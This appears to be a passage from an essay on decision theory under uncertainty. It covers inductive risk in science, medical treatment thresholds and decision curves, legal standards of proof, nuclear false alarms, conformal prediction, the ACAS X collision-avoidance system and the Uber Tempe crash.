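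Choices that scientists make before they have a probability to report are harder to deal with. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Douglas, 2007) and Douglas's earlier work argue that inductive risk affects these choices too. Her best-known case is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists had to classify borderline liver slides as cancerous or not. Calling doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign may leave people exposed. Douglas held that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion research, quotes her comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

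In principle, a pathologist could report a probability for each slide. But Brown (2024) argues in *For Values in Science* that a study involves too many choices, with consequences that differ too much, for scientists to pass them all on to the people who will use the results. One recent defense of Jeffrey treats the risks at each stage as uncertainties that add up to a total by the laws of probability. Brown objects that although uncertainties can be added this way, the harms that could follow from each choice may differ in kind.

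Defining the category whose probability a model estimates also requires judgment. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalyzed 960 descriptions of patients. Physicians had judged 64 of them to be clear emergencies. In another 384, they thought the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether the patient needed immediate emergency care. Counting these cases as emergencies raises the share of emergencies from 7% to 47%. Data cannot show which definition is correct, because that depends on how the probability will be used.

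Scientists also have to put their findings into a form that others can use, and Steele (2012) argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that advisers make value judgments when they do this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "more likely than not" for those above 50%. If the evidence supports a probability between 60% and 75%, the panel has to decide whether overstating the finding would be worse than understating it. The philosopher Gregor Betz had cited the IPCC as proof that scientists can avoid such judgments by hedging. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its claims. Reporting the whole range would help, but Brown points out that a heavily hedged statement may be too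 vague to use.

Support among philosophers for value-free science seems to have declined since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but separation still has defenders. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, renews Jeffrey's reply and argues that letting values into estimates conflicts with principles of scientific ethics. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, takes a middle position. Dressel imagines a perfectly rational scientist who knows all the available evidence and must choose, for example, whether to use a certain model. The scientist's threshold has the same form as Elkan's general formula, and a separate weight determines how much scientific consequences count compared with all others. The scientist can give the others no weight, so value judgments are avoidable in principle. Dressel argues that the scientist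 should still sometimes make them, with safeguards against wishful thinking and against imposing private values on people who rely on the results.

Jeffrey's main point, that a single verdict cannot serve people who would be harmed differently by the same error, withstands these objections. But they do show that the estimate itself depends partly on values. It would still be wrong to raise a probability because a miss would be terrible, since the harm would then count in both the estimate and the choice of action. A clinic can instead publish the definitions and borderline choices behind its estimate, and check whether different ones would change the decision.

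### The same dispute in machine learning

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies the argument to classifiers. A developer who trains a credit model with unequal error costs has to weigh a bank's willingness to take risks against its wish for security, which is a social value judgment. Measuring how well the finished model fits test data requires no such judgment, because the developer only compares predictions with known labels. Karaca concludes that values are less pervasive than Douglas suggested, and partly agrees with Jeffrey.

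Karaca also calls the choice of performance measure purely epistemic, or concerned only with the pursuit of truth. This is harder to accept because, as shown earlier, the Brier and logarithmic scores weight cost ratios differently and can rank two models in opposite orders. Someone who picks one as the sole criterion has partly decided which errors matter, even though calculating a Brier score requires no view about harm.

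Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, criticizes the view that everything in machine learning is value-laden because data never determine a unique model. Some design choices have good epistemic reasons. In an early network for reading handwritten digits, the designers restricted how the units were connected because they knew that useful visual features can appear anywhere in an image. But the training method also needed a smooth loss function, so they minimized squared error instead of the number of misread digits. They made this choice for convenience, which shows that designers can choose a loss function without considering harm.

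Misinterpreting results has costs too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried, with little success, to predict how people's lives would turn out. Wrongly concluding that lives are unpredictable could deprive people of effective help, and the opposite error could waste public money on algorithms that don't work. Nobody can assign a single cost ratio to such a general conclusion, because it may influence many policies. Reporting the strength of the evidence, as Jeffrey advises, seems better here than giving a verdict.

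### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Medicine has some of the most developed methods for stating costs. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and R is the net harm of treating one who doesn't, doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds R/(R + B). This is the threshold from the clinic example, written in terms of benefit and harm.

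In 1980, they added the option of an imperfect test. Let s be the share of diseased patients whom the test detects, f the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags, and T the harm of the test itself. Testing is better than withholding treatment when

p > (f × R + T) / (f × R + s × B),

and treating at once is better than testing when

p > [(1 − f) × R − T] / [(1 − f) × R + (1 − s) × B].

Suppose B is 10, R is 1, T is 0.1, and the test is right about 90% of patients in each group. The two thresholds are then 2.2% and 42%. The doctor should test the patient with a 15% risk but treat one with a 50% risk without testing. A negative result would still leave the second patient with a 10% risk, above the 9.1% treatment threshold, so the test could not change the decision.

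### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors often disagree about B and R, so a researcher evaluating a prediction model may not have an agreed ratio. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis for this situation. It calculates a model's net benefit at each threshold t that a reasonable doctor might use:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

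Here n is the number of patients, and the factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of t = 1/11, the factor is 1/10, so ten unnecessary referrals offset the benefit of finding one emergency. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

The table applies the formula to an invented model and 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have an emergency.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Emergencies found | False alarms | Net benefit of model | Net benefit of referring everyone |
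|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 140 | 610 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 120 | 265 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 25% | 90 | 120 | 0.050 | −0.133 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the model's net benefit is 120/1,000 − 265/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.0935, compared with 0.065 for referring everyone. The difference of 0.0285 is equivalent to avoiding 285 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 patients without missing any more emergencies. Net benefit ranks policies in the same order as expected loss, since multiplying it by 10 gives the reduction in expected loss compared with sending everyone home.

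A decision curve plots these values against the threshold. In this example, it would show that the model is useful to doctors with cost ratios of 3 or 10 but slightly harmful to those with a ratio of 30. Of the 250 patients the model rates below 3.2%, 10 (4%) have an emergency. The model underestimates these patients' risk, so the most cautious doctors should ignore it and refer everyone.

The curve doesn't show which range of thresholds is reasonable, so researchers have to ask doctors and patients, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise, a model's developer could highlight the range where the model looks best.

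Guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 by Ben Van Calster and colleagues supports this approach. They assessed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models by two criteria. The first was whether correct probabilities give the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either describes purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Only F1 met neither criterion. They recommended reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve.

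### Standards of proof as thresholds

In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. This threshold of 0.5 treats a mistake against either side as equally bad.

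A conviction threshold based on Blackstone's ratio fixes how a court weighs wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, but the number of each also depends on the strength of the cases that come to trial. People sometimes misread the ratio as a target for those numbers. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt. A court with a threshold of 0.91 convicts them all, including about five who are innocent, and no guilty person escapes.

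The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued against numerical proof in a 1971 article, *Trial by Mathematics*. He feared that jurors would give too much weight to evidence with a number attached and too little to other evidence. He also thought that asking jurors for a probability of guilt before they hear the evidence would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. And he thought that if a society tells defendants how much doubt it will tolerate, it loses something that trials are meant to express, even though everyone knows that courts make mistakes.

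Tribe also discussed a person hit by a blue bus in a town where one company runs 80% of the blue buses. That figure seems to exceed the civil standard, but if the injured person offers nothing else and does not explain why, the court may reasonably lower its estimate below 50%, because someone with a good case could usually produce more evidence. This is an objection to estimating the probability carelessly, not to having a threshold. The separate concern about what trials express could be a good reason for a court not to announce a number, but someone designing an automated system has to choose a threshold anyway, and hiding it would only make it harder to challenge.

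Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) criticizes probability thresholds for being based only on the case before the court, when the rule also affects what people do beforehand. A lower burden of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages some harmless ones that might look suspicious. The best rule depends on the size of these effects and on the costs of sanctions, and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty measures none of these.

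Suppose a kind of evidence is ten times as common among guilty defendants as among innocent ones. If half of all defendants are guilty, the evidence implies a 91% probability of guilt, just enough to convict. If convictions then deter enough offenders that only 20% of defendants are guilty, the same evidence implies 71%. A court with a fixed threshold of 91% would then stop convicting on this evidence, which would weaken the deterrence. Expected loss can still guide the choice of rule, but the calculation has to include everyone whose behavior the rule changes. A bank's fraud filter has the same problem if its threshold affects how many people attempt fraud.

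### Obtaining a cost ratio

The most direct method is to ask people how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to find one more emergency. If they say ten, the ratio of the loss from a missed emergency to the loss from an unnecessary referral is 10. Another method, the standard gamble, measures how bad an outcome is on a scale where death counts as 1. People choose between living with a disability for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If they are indifferent when the risk of death is 20%, the disability has a loss of 0.2. If half of missed emergencies cause this disability and the rest do no lasting harm, a miss has an average loss of 0.1. If an unnecessary referral has a loss of 0.01, the ratio is again 10.

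The answers depend on who is asked. People who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. Analysts can also infer such ratings from past choices, but this reproduces any bias or carelessness in those choices. A later section applies this method to language models.

Yamin and colleagues argue that no utility function is correct for everyone. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer may all reasonably want different trade-offs, partly because each bears different harms. A missed emergency mainly harms the patient, while an unnecessary referral also takes time from other patients and money from whoever pays.

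The result of averaging the groups' answers depends on whether one averages their cost ratios or their risk thresholds. Suppose patients propose a cost ratio of 20 and hospital managers propose 4. The average ratio is 12, which gives a threshold of 7.7%. The two groups' own thresholds are 4.8% and 20%, which average 12.4%. A patient with a 10% risk would go to hospital under the first method and home under the second. With three or more groups, the median avoids this problem because it selects the same group's view on either scale, but it can still ignore a minority that bears most of the harm. When the consequences fall almost entirely on one patient, that patient's own ratio seems the best choice, but when people share scarce beds, the ratio needs a public decision that those affected can contest.

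People who refuse to put two kinds of harm on one scale may still agree on what to do. In the earlier infection example, four policies differed in harm to others and in burden on the infected person, and the table added the two. Suppose instead that each unit of harm to others counts as w units of burden.

| Weight w on harm to others | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Do nothing |
| 0.06 to 4 | Daily tests and a mask |
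| 4 to 7 | Isolation at home |
| Above 7 | Detention |

Someone who counts harm to others three times as heavily as the burden, and someone who counts it half as heavily, should both choose tests and a mask. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of them would set the weight below 0.06 or above 4.

A sensitivity analysis gives the range of costs over which a decision stays the same. If the only choices are to refer or not, and correct choices cost nothing, referral is better whenever the ratio of the cost of a missed referral to the cost of an unnecessary one exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that referral is needed.

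| Chance of emergency | Refer if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 3% | 32 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 60% | 0.67 |

If a clinic's staff propose ratios from 8 to 30, they can refer the patient with a 15% chance without agreeing on a figure. If they propose ratios from 3 to 10, they have to resolve the disagreement because it affects whether to refer.

The range also depends on which actions are available. If the clinic can defer at a fixed cost of 0.5 false alarms, sending the 15% patient home is best when the ratio is below 3.3, and deferring is best at every higher ratio. Staff who disagreed about whether a miss was 4 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm would then agree to defer this patient.

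The clinic should vary the probability along with the costs. If the chance of an emergency could be anywhere from 10% to 20% and deferral is not possible, referral is better at any ratio above 9, and sending the patient home is better at any ratio below 4. Between 4 and 9, the staff need a more precise estimate, a narrower range of ratios, or both.

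## Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

To minimize expected harm, a decision-maker needs a probability accurate enough to determine which action is better. A clinic can estimate one from the records of thousands of past patients. A rare catastrophe may have no past cases, so reasonable estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of 100, and the best action can change within that range. This is probably the most serious objection to minimizing expected harm, because these are also the cases where a wrong choice does the most harm.

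### An alarm that is almost always false

Suppose the chance that a nuclear attack is under way at a given moment is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. A billion such moments would produce about 990 true alarms and a million false ones. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about one in a thousand.

Commanders could respond by firing missiles or sending up bombers, but they can recall only the bombers. The losses in the table are invented.

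| Action | No attack | Attack | Expected loss at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Send up bombers | 1 | 950 | 1.95 |
| Fire missiles | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With these losses, the commanders should wait. Sending up bombers adds 1 unit of loss if there is no attack and prevents 50 if there is one, so it is better than waiting when the chance of an attack exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If it prevented more than about 1,000 units, they should send up the bombers after every alarm. A needless missile launch starts a nuclear war, which is nearly as bad as the attack itself, so firing missiles has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of an attack is above about 95%.

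An alarm from this sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, so any error in the one-in-a-million figure carries over to the probability after the alarm. If the chance before the alarm was really one in 10,000, perhaps because of a political crisis, the alarm raises it to 9% and the bombers should take off. Nobody could tell from records which starting figure is right. But the commanders can still reject firing missiles, since a single alarm would justify it only if the chance beforehand was at least about 1.8%.

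A second sensor can help more than a better estimate of the prior probability. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the first sensor, and their errors are independent. If both give an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50%. If the first sensor gives an alarm but the radar detects nothing, the chance is only about one in 100,000.

### What officers weighed in real false alarms

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American command posts had to evaluate a possible missile threat. None was an attack, but the record is too short to determine the probability that such a detection is real. Even if one in 100 were real, there would be a 23% chance of seeing none in 147.

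On November 9, 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD officials later told Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

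On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed missiles coming from submarines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The fault was in a chip that handled NORAD's outgoing messages, so officers could still check those messages against data received directly from some of the sensors.

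Bomber crews had already started their engines. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting an engine did not commit anyone to a strike. They concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war. But the congressional audit office, GAO (1985), testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have gone further if the alarms had come during serious tension with Moscow. In the example, a crisis raises the probability of attack assigned before the alarm, so the same false data would look more convincing.

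Hart and Goldwater also advised keeping the officers who assess whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, although there had been little formal study of the question.

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches to a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) reports that the alert's strength made him suspicious, because he doubted that a real detection could have passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, though it could detect missiles only well after takeoff. Petrov disobeyed his instructions and reported a malfunction. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile launch.

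In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. His estimate of 50%, given decades later, is far above one in a thousand. Whether he chose well on that estimate depends on what his superiors would have done. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, said they would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. If so, reporting a possible attack would have done little harm. If they would have fired on his word, reporting one could have started a needless war.

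Soviet intelligence had a one-sided objective at the time. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov defined the agency's main objective from 1981 as not missing preparations for a nuclear strike or a real risk of war. An officer whose only objective is to avoid misses has no reason to doubt an alarm.

### Five alternatives to expected loss

Several other rules rely less on a single probability or give extra weight to the worst results. The table applies them to the three responses to the alarm, where ℓ(a, s) is the loss from action a in state s.

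| Rule | Quantity to minimize | Wait | Bombers | Missiles | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | max over s of ℓ(a, s) | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | Missiles |
| Minimax regret | max over s of [ℓ(a, s) − lowest loss possible in s] | 100 | 50 | 900 | Bombers |
| Worst-case expected utility | max over plausible p of expected loss | 100 | 95.9 | 900 | Bombers |
| Conditional value at risk | average loss in the worst share α of cases | 100 | 95.9 | 900 | Bombers |
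| Cap on disaster | expected loss, if P(ℓ ≥ L) ≤ ε | 1.00 | 1.95 | Not allowed | Wait |

Minimax loss ignores probabilities. It selects nuclear war here because the worst result of firing is slightly better than the worst result of waiting, and it would do so even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the state that occurs. It also ignores probabilities, and adding an option that nobody would choose can change its result. Suppose a fourth option prevents all harm from an attack but causes 2,000 units of harm if there is no attack. The regret in an attack is now 1,000 for waiting, 950 for bombers and 900 for missiles, so the rule's recommendation changes from bombers to missiles.

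Worst-case expected utility, stated here in losses, takes a range of probabilities and selects the action whose highest expected loss over that range is smallest. The table assumes that the chance of an attack is at most 10%. The rule ignores how plausible each value in the range is, so the choice depends heavily on where the range ends. If it ended at 1%, the worst-case expected losses would be 10 for waiting and 10.49 for bombers, and the commanders should wait.

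Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, here 1%. An attack has a 0.1% chance, so attacks make up a tenth of those cases, and the average loss from waiting is a tenth of 1,000. This gives the same figures as assuming a 10% chance of an attack. The rule leaves out how the action performs in the other 99% of cases, and it still needs a good estimate of the probability of an attack. If α shrinks to 0.1%, the worst cases are all attacks and the rule selects missiles, as minimax loss does.

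The cap in the table allows at most a 1% chance of losing 500 units or more. Firing missiles exceeds this cap, and waiting has the lower expected loss of the two remaining actions. Wald allowed this kind of limit for fatal errors. The cap doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds 500 units, and lowering it to 0.05% would rule out every action.

None of these rules removes the need to judge probability and harm. The first two leave out probability, which is hard to defend when a false alarm can start a war. Choosing the range, tail or cap for the last three still requires that judgment.

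### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past data to turn a model's output into a prediction set, a range of plausible states. The set contains the true state in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided that new cases come from the same source as the past ones.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) worked out how a cautious decision-maker should use such sets. This decision-maker aims to maximize value at risk, the highest utility that an action reaches with at least a given probability. Kiyani and colleagues proved that someone who knows only the prediction set should choose the action whose worst result within the set is best. With well-designed sets, this rule does as well on average as the best policy based on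 the full probabilities.

A test of the cautious method used chest X-rays, with four diagnoses and four actions. Maximizing expected utility with a calibrated model led to no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The cautious method reduced this to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. But the utilities probably explain much of the difference. Testing a healthy patient instead of doing nothing loses 6 points, while doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient instead of testing loses 8. If these were the only states and actions, doing nothing would maximize expected utility whenever the chance of COVID-19 was below about 43%. A hospital that considers a missed case much worse than a needless test could correct the utilities and still maximize expected utility.

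The cautious rule can also ignore a catastrophe completely. After the alarm, a set containing only "no attack" is right 99.9% of the time, so the rule selects waiting however terrible an attack would be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, raise this objection and instead minimize the worst expected loss that the guarantee allows. If the set can miss the true state with probability α, this is

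worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. If the set is "no attack" and α is 5%, the result is 50 for waiting and 48.45 for bombers, so the bombers should go up.

A guarantee that holds on average can also hide a dangerous action. If 90% of patients get a treatment that fails 2% of the time and 10% get surgery that fails 32% of the time, the overall failure rate is only 5%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with prediction sets whose guarantee holds separately for each action. In a similar X-ray test, its method was the only one to meet the target for every action. It made fewer critical errors than the 2025 method but guaranteed slightly less utility. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the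 approach to records that show only the result of the action taken.

Better forecasts can make this caution unnecessary. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a decision-maker who prepares for the worst probabilities consistent with the calibration tests a forecast has passed. If the forecast is decision calibrated, as defined earlier, the best cautious policy is to maximize expected utility as usual.

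Conformal methods are therefore most useful for fairly common decisions with plenty of data. Unless a set includes every state, guaranteeing that it misses at most one case in a million takes about a million past cases, and nobody has that many for nuclear attacks.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

Expected loss has the opposite problem when the possible harm has no upper limit. Suppose an adviser claims that waiting has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction, and counts extinction as 10¹⁵ units. This adds a million units to the expected loss of waiting, far more than the 900 from starting a nuclear war. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of enormous harm dominates a decision in this way. Firing missiles might also lead to extinction, so the decision would depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

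One remedy is to cap losses. With a cap of 10,000 units, the adviser's claim adds only 0.00001 units to the expected loss. But the system then ignores any harm above the cap. It would choose an 89% chance of losing a million units, which it counts as an expected loss of 8,900, over a certain loss of 9,000.

Another remedy is to treat probabilities below some level as zero. This can hide a large risk that is divided into small parts. If a plant has a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster each day, a cut-off of one in a million would ignore every day's risk, although the total over 10,000 days is about one in a thousand. Applying the cut-off before considering new evidence causes another problem. If the commanders rounded the initial one-in-a-million chance of attack down to zero, no alarm could raise it, because multiplying zero odds by 990 still gives zero.

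Both remedies can therefore ignore real dangers. Before adopting either, a decision-maker should check whether the proposed action carries a comparable risk of its own. In the missile example, firing does carry such a risk, which removes most of the argument for it.

### Keeping a decision reversible

A reversible action is valuable because better evidence may arrive before the decision-maker has to commit. Suppose the chance of an attack is 50%, as Petrov recalled, and a report will soon arrive from a radar with the error rates given earlier. An attack does at least 900 units of harm whatever the response, so even perfect information would leave an expected loss of 450. Firing at once adds 450 to that. If the commanders can still fire after an attack, waiting for the radar and then choosing adds only about 1. Even if an attack would destroy the missiles before they could be fired, waiting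 adds at most 50.

There isn't always time for this. On October 3, 1979, a warning system falsely reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered what to do with the "remaining four or five minutes".

Precautions can also provoke an irreversible response. Launching bombers, for example, is fully reversible only if the other side does not act on seeing them. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defense official would not rule it out.

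Before the June 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Afterward, the Pentagon required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors. For anything beyond basic precautions, NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack.

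## Decisions over time: aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving

Collision-avoidance systems decide whether to act at least once a second, using new measurements each time. A system can therefore wait even when acting now has a lower expected loss than never acting. New measurements may show that there is no danger, but waiting leaves less time to avoid a collision.

### What a second of waiting is worth

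Suppose there is a chance q that another aircraft is on a collision course, and the next measurement will settle whether it is. An alert costs A because it disrupts the flight, and a collision costs C. An alert now fails to prevent a collision with probability e₁, and an alert one second later fails with a higher probability e₂. The expected losses are

- alert now: A + q × e₁ × C
- wait: q × (A + e₂ × C).

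Waiting is therefore better when

q × (e₂ − e₁) × C < (1 − q) × A.

The left side is the collision risk that the delay adds, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a false alert. The table uses invented figures, with q = 10%, A = 1, C = 1,000 and e₁ = 0.1%.

| Failure rate of a later alert | Alert now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 2% | 1.1 | 2.1 | Alert now |

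Never alerting has an expected loss of 100, so a rule that compared only "alert now" with "never alert" would alert in both cases. The loss from deferring was fixed in the clinic, but here it rises as time runs out, and a system has to recalculate it at every step.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, it issues an instruction called a resolution advisory. It assumes that the pilot will respond after 5 seconds and picks the direction, up or down, that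 gives more separation. TCAS resembles a modal rule because it plans for a single predicted future, although engineers added many special rules to allow for sensor errors and differences between pilots.

Pilots do not always respond in the way TCAS was designed for. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, following an advisory that TCAS had issued and did not reverse.

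MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organizations developed a successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It starts from a model with as many as 10 million states, each describing the positions and velocities of both aircraft. For each state and each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next, allowing for variation in how quickly pilots respond. A near midair collision carries a large penalty, issuing an advisory carries a small one, and reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent adds further penalties.

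A computer then works backward from the moment of a possible collision, when the cost of each state is known. One step earlier, the expected cost of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action in s′. Repeating this step, a method called dynamic programming, gives the cost of every action in every state. In 2012, the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

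Each second during flight, the system uses sensor measurements to estimate the probability of each state. It weights the table's entries by these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose another aircraft at almost the same height is 60% likely to pass above and 40% likely to pass below, and the table contains these invented costs:

| Action | Passes above (60%) | Passes below (40%) | Expected cost |
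|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 50 | 2 | 30.8 |
| Descend | 2 | 50 | 21.2 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

A rule that acted on the most likely state would tell the pilot to descend. But waiting has the lowest expected cost, and descending becomes better only when the chance that the other aircraft passes above exceeds 87.5%. ACAS X delays some alerts in this way when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The table used in this method assumes the system will know the exact state from the next second on, so it can overstate how much the system will learn by waiting.

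### Tuning and simulated results

Engineers set the balance between collisions and alerts using simulations. They ran each version of ACAS X through recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS, and through artificial encounters based on a statistical model of US airspace. They also simulated specific procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, and deliberately difficult encounters. Over six rounds, experts compared the results with those of TCAS and with targets for safety and for disruptive advisories, then asked for changes. This let experts judge consequences they understood instead of abstract costs, but the outcome depended on the choice of encounters and targets.

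| Simulated result | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk, as a share of the risk without any system | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Advisories when aircraft planned to pass 500 feet apart | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories when aircraft planned to pass 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories on parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X cut the collision risk by nearly half and the overall alert rate by 40%. Changing the alert threshold would normally improve one and worsen the other. Improving both requires better predictions or better timing, so the gain cannot come from the choice of penalties alone.

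The increase on parallel approaches has a different cause. Aircraft intentionally fly close together on these approaches, but the engineers had not included such approaches in the model used to compute the table, so the system overestimated the danger. Raising the penalty for alerts would have been the wrong fix because it would also have suppressed useful alerts elsewhere.

### Permitted but not required

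The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) permits ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, alongside three versions of TCAS. An optional addition, ACAS Xo, handles operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers both as accepted systems in Europe. The International Federation of Airworthiness dates European approval to March 2025 and says ACAS Xa is already in service.

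In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026). The collision drew attention to ACAS Xa, but the new system would probably not have prevented it. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports testimony from the FAA's program manager that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, as designed, would have issued a resolution advisory, because both suppress these advisories at low height. Even a good table cannot help where a fixed rule blocks the actions it would recommend. In a simulation, a prototype for helicopters would have warned the helicopter's crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision.

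The NTSB has recommended requiring a suitable version of ACAS X on new aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a weaker measure, which would have a committee study a requirement for ACAS Xa. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November 2026 to require receivers that show pilots nearby traffic. These receivers are separate from ACAS X, and Congress still had to approve the deal. ACAS X therefore remains optional in the United States.

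### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

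The system labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", with only one label at a time. Some labels came with a typical goal, such as following a traffic lane. The system predicted an object's path from any such goal and the object's earlier positions, but stopped using those positions when the label changed. It assumed that anything labeled "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
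|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

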